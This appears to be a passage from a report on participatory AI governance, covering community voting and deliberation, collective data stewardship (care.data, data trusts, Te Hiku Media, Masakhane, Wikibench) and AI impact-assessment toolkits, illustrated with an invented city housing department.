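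Adding up rankings can also hide disagreement. The charity's participants were split over whether larger or smaller organisations should come first. If equal camps cancel each other out, size has almost no effect on the result, which neither camp asked for. A small group with a lot at stake can also be outvoted. If 95 tenants want inspectors to announce visits by text message and five have no mobile phone, texting wins under any ordinary voting rule. The department could avoid this by requiring that every tenant get notice in a form they can use, and letting people vote only on designs that meet it.

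People can rank only the options they are given. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues, using the example of school-assignment software, that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social justice. A family can rank five schools but may have no way to say that all five are short of teachers. Similarly, someone choosing whether surplus bread goes to a shelter or a pantry has no way to ask whether bread is what hungry families need. A "neither" button would record the objection, but somebody would need the authority to act on it.

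### Discussion before voting

One reply to these objections is to let people talk before they vote. For *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a website where participants discuss a concrete case and vote on whether to allow it, whatever the current rules say. They then propose or revise rules to match their decisions.

Students in two university courses used PolicyCraft to write rules for using AI in their coursework. One case might be a student asking a chatbot to correct the grammar in an essay. If the class agrees that this is fine but argues about the rule, the wording needs work. If students disagree about the case itself, they need to discuss what they think is wrong with it, because better wording won't help.

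Kuo and colleagues compared PolicyCraft with a similar system that didn't guide students through cases. Students who used PolicyCraft reached more agreement, gave their rules stronger support and found it easier to understand one another. After instructors and students revised the rules further, the rules became official course policy, so the participants had more influence than in any of the companies' exercises.

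Agreement doesn't prove that the rules were good, and classmates who all have to follow the same rules may agree more easily than landlords and tenants would. If 30 tenants talk for an evening and still split 17 to 13, the department will also need a voting rule. But the tenants will have heard each other's reasons, and one of them may have suggested an option that wasn't on the list. Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both name more deliberation as a way to improve their methods.

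### Simulated stakeholders

Since real discussions take time, some researchers have language models simulate them. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policymakers that does this in three steps. First, a language model proposes characters affected by a policy, each with a demographic background and a set of values. The characters then make proposals and object to each other's, and an objection stands if nobody answers it. Finally, the system reports how each position looks under different value systems, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the characters fail to agree, it reports the disagreement instead of forcing a compromise.

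Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the results carry the biases of the underlying models and that nobody should treat the results as a consultation with the population. Even much more accurate models wouldn't change the second point, because a consultation lets people speak for themselves, including to say something nobody predicted or to complain that the department left them out. A simulated tenant can't do that on a real tenant's behalf. The models in WeBuildAI also stood in for people, but those people had answered the questions, inspected the results and, in 15 cases, chosen the version that would vote on their behalf.

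A simulation could still help the housing department prepare. The department might use it to find a group missing from the invitation list, such as lodgers without a written lease, or to produce awkward cases for a panel to discuss. But a department short of money might run only the simulation, because a full run of KITA AI's three test modes takes several minutes, while WeBuildAI took a year. It could then publish a report on tenants' views without having consulted any tenants.

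## How do communities take part in decisions about data?

The housing department's 3,000 complaints could be useful to people other than its inspectors. A university might want them to study asthma, and an insurer might want them to set its prices. The usual way to settle such requests is to ask each tenant for consent.

### Where individual consent falls short

Suppose the 40 flats in one block share their pipes, and an insurer offers each tenant a $20 voucher for permission to read their complaints. Thirty accept. Their complaints show that the pipes leak, so the insurer raises the price of contents insurance for the whole block. The ten who refused pay the same increase as everyone else. This is the horizontal link that Viljoen describes, and a clearer consent form wouldn't remove it.

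The thirty who accepted didn't decide much either, because each could only say yes or no to the insurer's terms, and couldn't insist that it leave prices alone. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) also says that individuals can rarely negotiate over their data, and suggests that groups discuss a proposed use together and give "collective consent".

Medical records raise the same problem, because a family doctor's notes often cover several generations. *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data* lists this as one reason people who support reusing health data in general may still object to reusing their doctor's records.

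Collective consent takes away an outvoted tenant's ability to refuse. It therefore works best as an addition to individual rights, with each tenant still free to withdraw their own complaints.

### care.data and the social licence

An activity has a social licence when the public accepts it, which can require more than obeying the law. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* traces the idea to the sociologist Everett Hughes, who wrote in the 1950s about what communities allow certain professions to do. Mining companies later found that a legal permit didn't stop local people from opposing a mine.

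A 2012 law gave England's care.data programme its legal basis by setting up a national information centre with the power to collect patients' records from family doctors (GPs). GPs' contracts obliged them to send the records every month unless a patient opted out. The programme's six aims included better care and economic growth through health research.

NHS England, which ran care.data, sent leaflets to 26.5 million households. According to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, the leaflets didn't mention care.data directly and looked like junk mail because they were addressed to households. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, add that the leaflet had no opt-out form and covered the benefits of sharing records but not the risks. The information centre had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with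 rare diseases. NHS England suspended the programme in February 2014, within weeks of starting the campaign, and closed it in 2016.

Carter and colleagues think a better leaflet from NHS England would not have been enough, because people who join medical research seldom rely on the details of an information sheet. They look for signs that the people running a study are trustworthy, and care.data gave them few. It changed the family doctor's role from keeping patients' secrets to supplying data, and left it unclear who would use the records and for whose benefit. The public also had few chances to influence the policy.

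This explanation is persuasive but hard to test, because these faults occurred together and the paper doesn't measure how much each one mattered. The idea of a social licence is also hard to use in practice, because nobody issues one and officials may learn that they lack it only when people object. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had argued that the public would accept freer use of records than the regulators allowed. But most of what researchers knew about patients' support came from people who had agreed to take part in a particular study, and who may feel differently about a monthly copy of everyone's records.

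### Who decides what, and when

The Ada Lovelace Institute based its five-level version of Arnstein's ladder on more than 100 cases of people taking part in decisions about data. The table places the main arrangements on those levels.

| Level | Example | Who decides | When people take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Public register of algorithms | The organisation that holds the data | After the decision |
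| Consult | Survey or public workshop | The organisation, after hearing people's views | Usually once, during planning |
| Involve | Citizens' jury | The organisation, after the jury makes recommendations | For days or months, before a policy is final |
| Collaborate | Data trust | Trustees, under agreed terms | Mainly when the terms are written |
| Empower | Data cooperative | Members, who set the rules for using the data | For as long as they are members |
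| Empower | Community council with authority over access | The council, which can refuse a request | Whenever someone asks for the data |

In a **citizens' jury** on data reuse, members of the public question specialists and then recommend when an organisation should share data. British juries have considered partnerships between the health service and companies, and how much explanation people should get for a decision made with AI. But the organisers choose the question, and the body that receives the recommendations can ignore them.

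Denmark came closest to making such advice permanent. From 1986 the Danish Board of Technology had a legal duty to inform citizens and politicians about new technologies. At its consensus conferences, members of the public heard from experts, wrote a report and sent it to parliament. Two of these panels advised against spending public money on food irradiation and on genetic modification, and parliament endorsed both recommendations. Parliament abolished the board in 2011 amid cuts in public funding. A foundation continues the work without the legal duty. The panels weren't about data, but the case shows that a body that depends on parliament for money can be abolished even if parliament has endorsed its advice.

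In a **data trust**, people place data, or their rights over it, in the hands of trustees who must put the contributors' interests ahead of their own. Tenants, for example, could write terms that allow medical research and forbid insurance pricing, and the trustees would then decide each request without another vote. How well a trust protects contributors depends on its terms and on who appoints the trustees. The abandoned Sidewalk Toronto project proposed a civic data trust only after the partnership behind the project had formed.

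Data trusts have attracted interest, but there is little evidence about how well they work. As of 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute had found no pilot that successfully built public deliberation into the running of a data-sharing partnership. In *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship*, Field Reid and Modhvadia (2024) found that most of the participatory schemes they could identify were data trusts, probably because a trust has a clear legal basis. They also concluded that many of the proposed mechanisms were still theoretical, or too new to show whether they would last.

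A **data cooperative** is an organisation that its members own and run. Salus Coop, which residents of Barcelona founded in 2017, collects health data for research. It wrote a licence with members of the public that sets five conditions. Researchers may use the data only for health research, must work for a public institution, university or foundation, and may not identify anyone. They must publish the results free of charge, and each donor can change the conditions or withdraw at any time. Members set the general rules together, and each keeps control over their own records.

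A cooperative takes up its members' time, which excludes people who have little to spare. It also can't sell shares to outside investors, so it usually needs grants.

UK Biobank has lasted since 2006 by asking much less of people. It holds samples and health records from 500,000 volunteers, who can withdraw whenever they like, and approved researchers pay a fee for access. The Ada Lovelace Institute classes this as collaboration, which seems generous because volunteers have no vote on which companies receive the data. UK Biobank's success shows that many people will contribute to research without a vote if they trust the purpose. But minority groups tend to be missing from biobanks, which may mean that people who don't trust the purpose stay away.

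### The CARE principles

Researchers often judge open data by whether others can find it, access it, combine it with other data and reuse it. For Indigenous peoples, whose knowledge outsiders have often taken without permission, easy reuse can be the problem. The CARE principles, which Indigenous researchers and their allies published in full in 2020, add four conditions:

- **Collective benefit:** the people whom the data concerns should gain from it as a group.
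- **Authority to control:** they should govern how others collect and use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data must show how they support the people's self-determination.
- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, from collection to later reuse.

The principles apply to data about a people's land, language and customs as well as data about individuals. Each people has to decide for itself who should exercise the authority, because the principles don't specify this.

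### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, usually called Te Hiku Media, began in 1990 as a radio station in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs to five Māori tribes, or iwi, and has recorded their elders for decades. Its own history, *HE REO TUKU IHO, HE REO ORA*, describes how those recordings became training data for AI.

Elders and other native speakers made the main decision about the station's purpose before any of the software existed. On 30 May 2013 they met at Mahimaru Marae, a communal meeting place, and passed two resolutions that moved the station towards digital work. They confirmed that its aim was to pass on the language particular to their homelands. The station opened its own online archive the next year, partly because 84% of the tribes' members live outside those homelands.

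By 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of recordings, but transcribing them by hand was very slow. A state-funded project then set out to teach computers Māori. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how Te Hiku worked with Dragonfly Data Science, a local company, to build a tool that turns Māori speech into text. The elders' aim gave the software a specific problem to solve, unlike projects that start with a model and look for a use.

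Te Hiku's licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they came from, without claiming to own them, and any benefit must go back to those people. It doesn't release the data openly, and it handles requests for the data and tools under Māori custom. Its partners accept similar limits. The terms of a project with RNZ, the public broadcaster, forbid rebroadcasting or reusing recordings in any way the parties haven't agreed to.

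The case against this policy is that open data would let more people build Māori software, including people Te Hiku has never heard of. Te Hiku answers that most Indigenous people lack the money and equipment to benefit from open data, so releasing it would mainly help companies that have both. This answer is reasonable while that gap lasts, but the policy lets Te Hiku decide who else can use the data. Te Hiku's history gives no example of a request it refused or a dispute between the tribes, so it is hard to judge how the arrangement would handle either.

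Te Hiku also had advantages that a new council would lack. Before anyone asked it for training data, it already had owners and trustees and had spent more than 20 years earning people's trust. Its later language project, Papa Reo, has state funding for seven years from 2020, and Te Hiku will have to show whether it can pay for its independence when that grant ends.

The wider argument in New Zealand continues. In June 2026, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported warnings from Māori experts that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protection. *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) described a new partnership that aims to build AI around Māori custom. In November, the technologist Amber Craig argued that the data should stay in Māori hands because large technology companies "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous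 knowledge*).

### Masakhane's open approach

Like Te Hiku, Masakhane, the African translation community, wants speakers to direct work on their own languages, but it publishes nearly everything. *Masakhane* (2020) dates the community's founding to a 2019 meeting of African machine learning researchers. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, report that it drew members from at least 20 countries within about a year. A member who joined to translate school materials might end up building models.

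Participants chose which languages to work on. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 benchmarks, each a translation model with a score that later researchers can try to beat. The benchmarks include translation from English into 39 African languages. A group of Nigerians translated their own stories and theses into Yoruba and Igbo to make the training data more representative of their culture. In Namibia, a participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about their clothing, songs and prayers.

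Eleven volunteer speakers also corrected 707 machine translations of text from a COVID-19 survey and public talks. Most of the models had been trained on JW300, a collection of religious texts, and researchers usually rated them with BLEU, which scores how closely the wording of a machine translation matches a human translation, from 0 to 100. The second score below compares each model's wording with the volunteers' corrections.

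| Language | BLEU on religious texts | BLEU on the COVID-19 survey, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Shona | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 |

On the survey, the Dendi model produced almost no translations that a speaker could keep, though a developer who saw only the first column might have thought it about as usable as the Pidgin model. Part of the drop comes from the change of subject from scripture to health questions, but people need translation for both.

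The results for Igbo show how hard it is for one person to represent all of a language's speakers. Igbo has many dialects and the model mixed them, so the evaluator had to pick one to correct towards. Someone from another town might have given the same model a different score. Two people who checked Hausa translations agreed with each other only moderately.

Nekoto and colleagues didn't compare Masakhane with a conventional research team, so the results can't show how much participation added. But for many of these languages nobody had published a human evaluation before, and a team without speakers couldn't have done one. More than ten participants later published their own research. In 2021 the community released MasakhaNER, a dataset of news articles in ten African languages in which speakers marked the names of people, places and organisations.

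Openness made this growth easier because people could build on earlier work without permission. It also meant that Masakhane gave up the control that Te Hiku kept, so companies can use Masakhane's work too. The better policy probably depends on the material. Strangers can copy a translated health survey with little harm, but copying a recording of a dead relative might do a great deal.

### Writing the labels and the test

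A community can influence a model without holding all its training data, by deciding what counts as a right answer. Wikipedia's volunteers have software that flags edits likely to damage an article. Volunteers labelled edits as damaging or not to train and test the main tool, ORES, but each edit went to one person working alone.

Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built Wikibench, a system that lets Wikipedia volunteers label edits together. A volunteer chooses an edit, labels it and states how confident they are. Others add their own labels and discuss the edit. Anyone can then change the shared label to reflect the consensus, much as they would change an article. The system also keeps the individual labels, so later users can see where people disagreed.

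Twelve volunteers used it for a week and labelled 757 edits. They soon disagreed about an edit that added links to an article already full of them. Some thought it harmed the article, and others thought it was just unhelpful. The researchers' definition covered only whether an edit damages the article, which didn't settle the disagreement, so the volunteers rewrote it to say that an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse is not damaging. They also removed edits that only administrators could see, and wrote a statement restricting how others on Wikipedia may use the dataset.

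The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had developed a model called Revert-Risk to replace ORES. Revert-Risk learned from which edits other people had undone, and it predicted those edits better than ORES did. But ORES did better when the models were tested on the volunteers' labels. Given a random damaging edit and a random harmless one, ORES ranked the damaging edit as riskier 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk.

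This is probably because people undo edits for many reasons. In one case, a vandal kept undoing the work of someone repairing an article, and Revert-Risk flagged the repair. A housing department could make the same mistake if it trained its tool on which complaints inspectors had closed quickly, because some complaints close when the tenant gives up.

Twelve volunteers can't represent all of Wikipedia, and damaging edits made up a larger share of their dataset than of the site's edits as a whole, so the five-point gap may not hold across the site. But in a separate check, Kuo and colleagues asked five other volunteers to judge 33 edits on which the old and new labels differed, and their consensus tended to match the new labels. The exercise was also fairly cheap. At $150 each, payments to the twelve came to at most $1,800, or about $2.40 an edit, not counting the researchers' time. The test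 set provided evidence, but it gave the volunteers no power to stop the replacement.

### Money, speed and legal force

Most of these schemes depend on money that someone else can withdraw. People who had set up or studied such schemes repeatedly told Field Reid and Modhvadia about two barriers: too few people to run the participation and no lasting funds. A city that wants a tenants' council to outlive its first grant could charge researchers for access to data, as UK Biobank does, but the council would then have a reason to approve requests it might otherwise refuse.

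A jury can also take months to convene and reach a conclusion, which is too slow in an epidemic. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners tried a quicker online version during COVID-19. A standing council should be faster than a jury, because its members already know the data and the rules.

Legal force is harder to obtain. Field Reid and Modhvadia found that legislation protects people's data rights but doesn't explicitly require participatory schemes. Licences like Te Hiku's and Salus Coop's work best when people have to ask for the data, but a company can copy recordings from a public website without asking. In RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, one speaker calls New Zealand "quite young" in its laws on AI and data sovereignty.

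Te Hiku kept the recordings on its own platform so that nobody could use them without asking. Tenants can't do the same because the housing department holds their complaints. They would need the department to agree in writing, before the insurer asks for the complaints, to release nothing to outsiders without the council's approval.

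## What do the toolkits ask a project team to do?

A housing department that wants to involve tenants in its inspection tool could adapt the meetings and forms in the dozens of toolkits that researchers, companies and non-profits have published. Few of these toolkits would help it talk to tenants, though, because most are for software developers.

### Ethics as a programmer's job

For *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Wong, Madaio and Merrill studied 27 AI ethics toolkits. In 2021 they searched the web as a practitioner might and checked recent research papers. They found 57 candidates, excluded those that seemed little used or gave no specific guidance, and chose 27 of the rest for variety. Technology companies made 16 of the 27, and 11 included open-source code.

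In most of the toolkits studied, an individual programmer or data scientist runs technical checks, even when the toolkit's makers describe fairness as a social problem that needs many people's involvement. Toolkits that recommend consulting outsiders rarely explain how to find them or work with them. One toolkit for governments calls for "power-aware" community engagement but offers no way to achieve it. A data scientist in a housing department could complete the technical checks and confirm that an AI tool is equally accurate in every district without learning that tenants in one district are afraid to complain.

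Many toolkits also assume that someone who notices a problem can get it fixed. A set of cards from the design company IDEO encourages any team member to raise a "pause flag" over a feature that doesn't feel human-centred. But only one of the 27 toolkits had resources to help employees organise so that managers would have to listen. A junior analyst who raises a flag may not be able to change anything, since even a former head of Michigan's unemployment agency couldn't stop its automated fraud rules.

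Wong and colleagues read only English-language toolkits and didn't try to make their sample representative, so the sample can't show how common these faults are. They advise toolkit makers to cover the non-technical side of the work, help teams engage people without technical training, and treat ethics as a matter for collective action.

Designing a toolkit with its users doesn't guarantee any of this. For *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) worked with 14 AI practitioners and six legal compliance experts. Such a group can judge whether a company could fill in the template, but may not know what a tenant would want it to cover.

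### 132 questions for an agency's staff

*The Situate AI Guidebook* helps public agencies decide whether to go ahead with a proposed AI tool, and on what conditions. Most toolkits start after someone has decided to build. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) designed the guidebook with 32 people between November 2022 and June 2023: seven agency leaders, seven people who developed or analysed AI tools, seven frontline workers, such as social workers, and 11 community advocates. Most came from four US agencies and three advocacy groups.

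Each participant first suggested questions that an agency should discuss before going ahead. The researchers showed them earlier participants' questions only afterward, to avoid steering their first ideas. This process produced 132 questions under four headings. The last column of the table applies one question from each heading to the inspection tool.

| Heading | Questions | Example | In the invented city |
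|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | If the tool worked perfectly, "What additional problems might this create elsewhere in the system?" | It finds 500 urgent homes a week, and inspectors can visit 60 |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? | A tenant has no way to appeal against a low score |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | "Has the definition of the data changed over time?" | Until last year, "no heating" didn't include a boiler that works for an hour a day |
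| Organisational governance | 24 | How does the team that will monitor the tool differ from the ideal one? | The team is one clerk, on Friday afternoons |

One participant's experience was much like the first example. Leaders at the participant's agency had asked for a model to find fraud in cases that weren't already under suspicion. The developer came to think that the leaders mainly liked the idea of the model, and that it would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate. Discussing a perfect version of the model could have shown this before anyone looked at the data.

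Kawakami and colleagues tried to avoid yes-or-no questions, because these can turn a discussion into form-filling. But open questions take longer to discuss. At five minutes each, the guidebook's 132 questions would take 11 hours. The guidebook therefore marks one or two questions in each subsection as recommended. A team that answers only those has 19 questions under the first heading instead of 52, which would take about an hour and a half.

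The researchers propose four stages:

1. A facilitator from the agency chooses which headings to cover and whom to invite.
2. The group discusses the recommended questions and any others it wants to add. The facilitator records disagreements and questions that nobody can answer yet.
3. The facilitator writes a report with the group's recommendation, its main reasons, any tasks needed to support it, and the main arguments against it. The group meets again as people complete the tasks.
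4. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings, opens an online forum for anonymous comments and reports back on what it will do about them.

Suppose eight of ten staff at the housing department's workshop favour buying the tool. Two inspectors object that it will keep sending them to buildings they already know. The report could recommend going ahead only if the tool passes a test, and record the inspectors' objection beside that recommendation. The follow-up task would be to inspect 200 randomly chosen homes and count how many of the serious faults were in homes the tool had ranked low. If most were, the group could meet again and recommend stopping.

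An early version of the process required the group to agree before it could move on. Participants thought this was impractical, since staff in different jobs have different values and goals, and unnecessary, since they mainly wanted to find out where people disagreed. Dropping the requirement was sensible, because it would put pressure on the two inspectors to give in. But without it, their objection can't block anything. The process has no pass mark, and it ends in a recommendation that the agency's leaders could reject.

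Some frontline workers doubted they would speak freely in a room with their directors. One suggested meeting separately first and bringing their concerns in writing. The same worker wanted attendance made compulsory, because busy staff would otherwise skip the workshop and those who came might not represent the rest.

Residents have a smaller role. Kawakami and colleagues suggest inviting community members to discuss the societal and legal questions, but say the current version isn't designed for conversations with people outside the agency. Many residents would first hear of the tool at stage four, after staff have made their recommendation. One of the community advocates had warned about this kind of delay, in which people give feedback but "the tool is already created".

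### Two sessions with residents

City staff who want to start with residents can use Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*. Data & Society is an American research non-profit, and it made the toolkit with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. The May 2026 version is for organisations without large technical teams, which assess a system by talking to the people it is most likely to affect. The work has four steps:

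1. **Outreach:** staff decide which groups to involve and write to organisations that represent them.
2. **Sessions:** each group attends an introduction to AI and then a discussion of the system in question.
3. **Analysis:** staff draw out the main questions and concerns.
4. **Report:** staff write up the process, preferably publish the result, and share it with the people who took part.

The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan*, from the Data & Society team behind the toolkit, is a form for the first step. Staff name the groups that seldom influence their decisions about technology. They then search for evidence that the type of AI they are considering works less well for some people, and list which local people might suffer if the problem persists. They use these answers to choose at least three groups, then look for organisations that have direct contact with each group, full-time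 staff and an interest in policy.

This is more practical than an instruction to "engage stakeholders". For the inspection tool, it might lead the team to a tenants' union, a refugee aid group and the inspectors' own union, but the team would probably miss tenants whom no organisation represents, such as lodgers without a lease.

The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Session 2 Run of Show* sets out a timetable for the second session, using a camera project as the example. City staff explain the technology in five to seven minutes, and participants need no technical knowledge. Participants then have ten minutes for first reactions and 15 minutes each for hopes, concerns and expectations about data, such as who can see it and how long the city keeps it.

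Staff are instructed on the outreach form to seek views on whether the city should use the technology at all, but the suggested questions don't include this one. People can still say no when a facilitator asks about their concerns, but they may assume the city has already decided to use it. Adding the question would take perhaps ten minutes.

The toolkit also has a frank list of what the sessions require:

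- two 90-minute sessions for each partner organisation
- publicity through several channels
- an accessible room with a screen, and ideally movable tables
- trained interpreters
- gift cards for participants and a fee for the partner organisation
- snacks and childcare
- someone to answer the public's questions afterwards
- enough time to prepare all this.

With three groups of 12 tenants and a $50 gift card per tenant per session, the cards alone would cost $3,600 for the two sessions on the resource list. The list omits the final session described in the timetable document, in which staff bring their analysis back to the groups for comment. A department that budgets from the list could easily skip this session, where tenants can say that staff have misunderstood them.

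Data & Society's starter guide, *Start Here*, recommends beginning during problem formulation, but the materials also cover later phases: asking vendors for information, running a pilot, assessing it and putting the system into use. The last phase listed is a "PR emergency". A city that first opens the toolkit at that point is probably trying to calm residents more than to get their advice, though residents may still welcome a meeting after bad headlines.

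Data & Society says its process doesn't measure a system's effects. Tenants might warn that people on some blocks never call 311, but someone would still have to find out how many faults go unreported there.

### What the pilots changed

Data & Society developed the method in three pilots, whose results are less encouraging than the templates. The first was in San José, whose housing inspection model was discussed earlier. In July 2023 the city council told staff to test whether cameras and software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. Staff mounted cameras on a city vehicle, and vendors used the pictures to train their software to recognise potholes and dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles with people living in them.

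*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents in the sessions feared the city would use the system to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. While the assessment was under way, The Guardian published a front-page story that raised many of the same concerns. After the public reaction, the city shifted its focus from detecting tents and lived-in vehicles towards road safety, which residents in the sessions had named as a priority.

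Young and Kneese think the newspaper did more than the assessment to make the city act. They worked on the assessment side, so they had little reason to understate its effect. The sessions still seem to have mattered, because when the city needed an alternative, they gave it one that residents wanted.

It is less certain how far the city changed course. In September 2025, *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* (Dorsey, 2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the programme helps to clear from roads, though the reporter may have used an old description. That December, the US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described a test focused on road hazards, with 97% accuracy in detecting potholes. That figure doesn't show whether potholes were what residents most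 wanted the city to find.

The second pilot was about Zuzi, a chatbot that a South African non-profit, then named Kwanele, built on GPT-4 to help survivors of gender-based violence understand their legal options. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes two workshops, each two hours long, with 27 participants, including survivors, social workers and police. In the first, participants invented a character who turns to the chatbot after an assault, and imagined what she might ask and what could go wrong. The character let them draw on their experience without having to tell their own stories. In the second, they tried the chatbot themselves.

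They found problems that a general accuracy test would probably have missed. An abuser might check the phone and see the conversation. The chatbot told people not to share personal details and then asked where they were. It suggested talking to "someone you trust", which participants found condescending because many survivors have nobody. One person said its questions felt like a police interrogation. Others liked its tone and the chance to get help without speaking to a counsellor.

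Kwanele's staff mainly wanted comments they could pass to the developers to improve the chatbot. They promised modest changes, such as better definitions of consent and a review of how the chatbot handles local services, but made no formal changes during the assessment. Some participants had doubted whether AI was right for this purpose, and Data & Society concluded that the developers may not have been ready for that question. The project continued, and the BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy* reports that the organisation's app has 13,000 users, by its team's count.

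The workshops were in English and included no children or rural survivors from outside Kwanele's network, so even a developer who acted on every comment would have missed some of the people most at risk. The third pilot, with a wellness company in San Francisco, raised the worry that people might become dependent on a chatbot. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which summarises all three pilots, warns that such assessments risk becoming symbolic without a commitment to act.

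### Questions for residents to ask

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is for residents and campaigners who want to question officials about a system, even if the agency doesn't want to hear from them. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits* describes how Krafft, Young and colleagues developed it in Seattle with the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and two other civil rights groups, one that represents Muslims and one that preserves the history of Japanese Americans' wartime imprisonment. They paid three panels of activists to criticise drafts, and released the toolkit in May 2020.

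The toolkit has four parts, all short enough to print. One is a flowchart that helps people work out whether a technology is an automated decision system, a category that can include some uses of Microsoft Excel. Another is a map of how such a system's parts connect, and a third is a worksheet that separates the system's purpose, as stated by the vendor and the government, from the ways someone could misuse it.

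The fourth part is a list of questions for officials and vendors. Some are about errors, such as "How are users of the system trained to recognize and resolve errors?" Others, such as whether the city will reuse the data for another purpose, are about injustice that can occur even when a system works as intended. The civil rights groups wanted tough questions that an official could answer, so an official who can't say whether anyone has independently tested the inspection tool reveals a gap that the department could have filled.

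Seattle's laws gave these questions unusual force. Under a 2017 ordinance, the city had to publish a list of its surveillance technologies and write a report on each, with input from a community working group. Residents could comment, and the city council reviewed the reports when deciding whether to approve the technologies. Without such a list, residents of other cities may never find out that a system exists.

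### Guidance for companies and cities

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and its partner SocietyInside wrote the *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) for any organisation that designs AI products or services. More than 300 people and groups contributed. The framework sets three conditions for involving people properly: the purpose must go beyond the organisation's own interests, people must be able to see that the process is fair and competent, and their involvement must make a significant difference to decisions or to the product.

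The framework is most useful for deciding what to tell people before the first meeting. A department that can't change its budget or has already signed a contract should say so in advance so that people can decide whether to come. Its list of common worries also helps staff prepare. Participants may think nothing they say will change anything, and developers may fear that participants don't know enough or that each concession will lead to another demand.

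One of its exercises needs more care. Staff place groups on a grid according to how much a system affects them and how much influence they have. The worked example places people who know little about AI, such as elderly communities, under low influence and low impact. An 80-year-old tenant in an unheated flat may never have heard of AI, but the inspection ranking could affect them more than almost anyone. Staff who copied the example would place that tenant among the groups they are most likely to ignore.

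ECNL tested the framework with the chat platform Discord in 2023 and 2024, on software that detects abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. It worked directly with Discord's engineers as well as its policy staff, and had the support of the chief legal officer. ECNL reports that joining while the products were still ideas let it influence several of them, but it had less to show people and the discussion had less direction. This is ECNL's assessment of its own pilot, and Discord had chosen to take part.

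In the same period, Amsterdam used the framework for "scan bikes", which use image recognition to monitor public spaces. The city wrote an engagement plan with goals, methods and a budget, and took residents' views into account in the design. Residents valued being able to influence the bikes' development. Some said WhatsApp or email would suit them better than the city's existing channels.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gives similar guidance in a series of workbooks for public-sector teams. A team identifies the people a project could affect, considers how its members' backgrounds might limit what they notice, and decides how closely to involve others. It then writes a stakeholder impact assessment and revisits it as the project moves from design to use.

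### Who can stop a project?

| Toolkit | Who uses it | When | Who can end the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situate AI Guidebook | Staff of a public agency | Before the decision to build or buy, then again as plans change | Leaders, perhaps on the staff's recommendation |
| Data & Society's toolkit | City staff, with community organisations | Ideally at problem formulation, but also up to and after launch | The city, perhaps after hearing objections |
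| Algorithmic Equity Toolkit | Residents and campaigners | When a city proposes a system or already uses one | Elected officials, under public pressure |
| ECNL's framework | Companies, public bodies and non-profits | From the first discussion of a product's purpose through its use | The organisation |
| Turing workbooks | Public-sector teams | From design through use | The team or its managers |

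In every row, the people a system affects depend on someone else to stop it. The toolkits' makers can't change that, because they have no authority over the organisations that use them. But the housing department's director could promise in writing, before the first session, to pause the purchase if two of the three tenants' groups object. That would take less work than filling in any of the templates, and tenants would know how their attendance could affect the decision.

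A department might avoid a toolkit that came with such a promise. Kawakami and colleagues suspect that agencies will need outside incentives to use even the guidebook, which includes no veto. Some governments now require their own assessments.

### Are the toolkits used, and do they change decisions?

There is little evidence that people use these toolkits, and much of it comes from the toolkits' makers. Wong and colleagues wanted to include only toolkits that practitioners used, but had to estimate use from signs such as search rankings and practitioners' own lists of toolkits. They also cite a review of 77 toolkits, many of which lacked the instructions or training that would help an organisation adopt them.

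Data & Society's *Our Impact* reports that its work with San José and the GovAI Coalition helped spread educational materials to more than 900 government bodies, but it doesn't show how many of them held a session or changed a plan. The agencies that helped design the Situate AI Guidebook intended to try it, and Kawakami and colleagues call the online guidebook a work in progress. Krafft and colleagues tested the finished Algorithmic Equity Toolkit in a one-hour video call with local civil rights groups. Two people who were campaigning on state laws said they would use it in that work, but a promise made to the toolkit's makers at the end of a call is weak evidence of later use.

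A good toolkit can also fail because it doesn't fit into people's working day, which is partly why designers hesitated to adopt the early AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit. The Situate AI Guidebook addresses this problem with a modular design that lets an agency add a few questions to a meeting it already holds.

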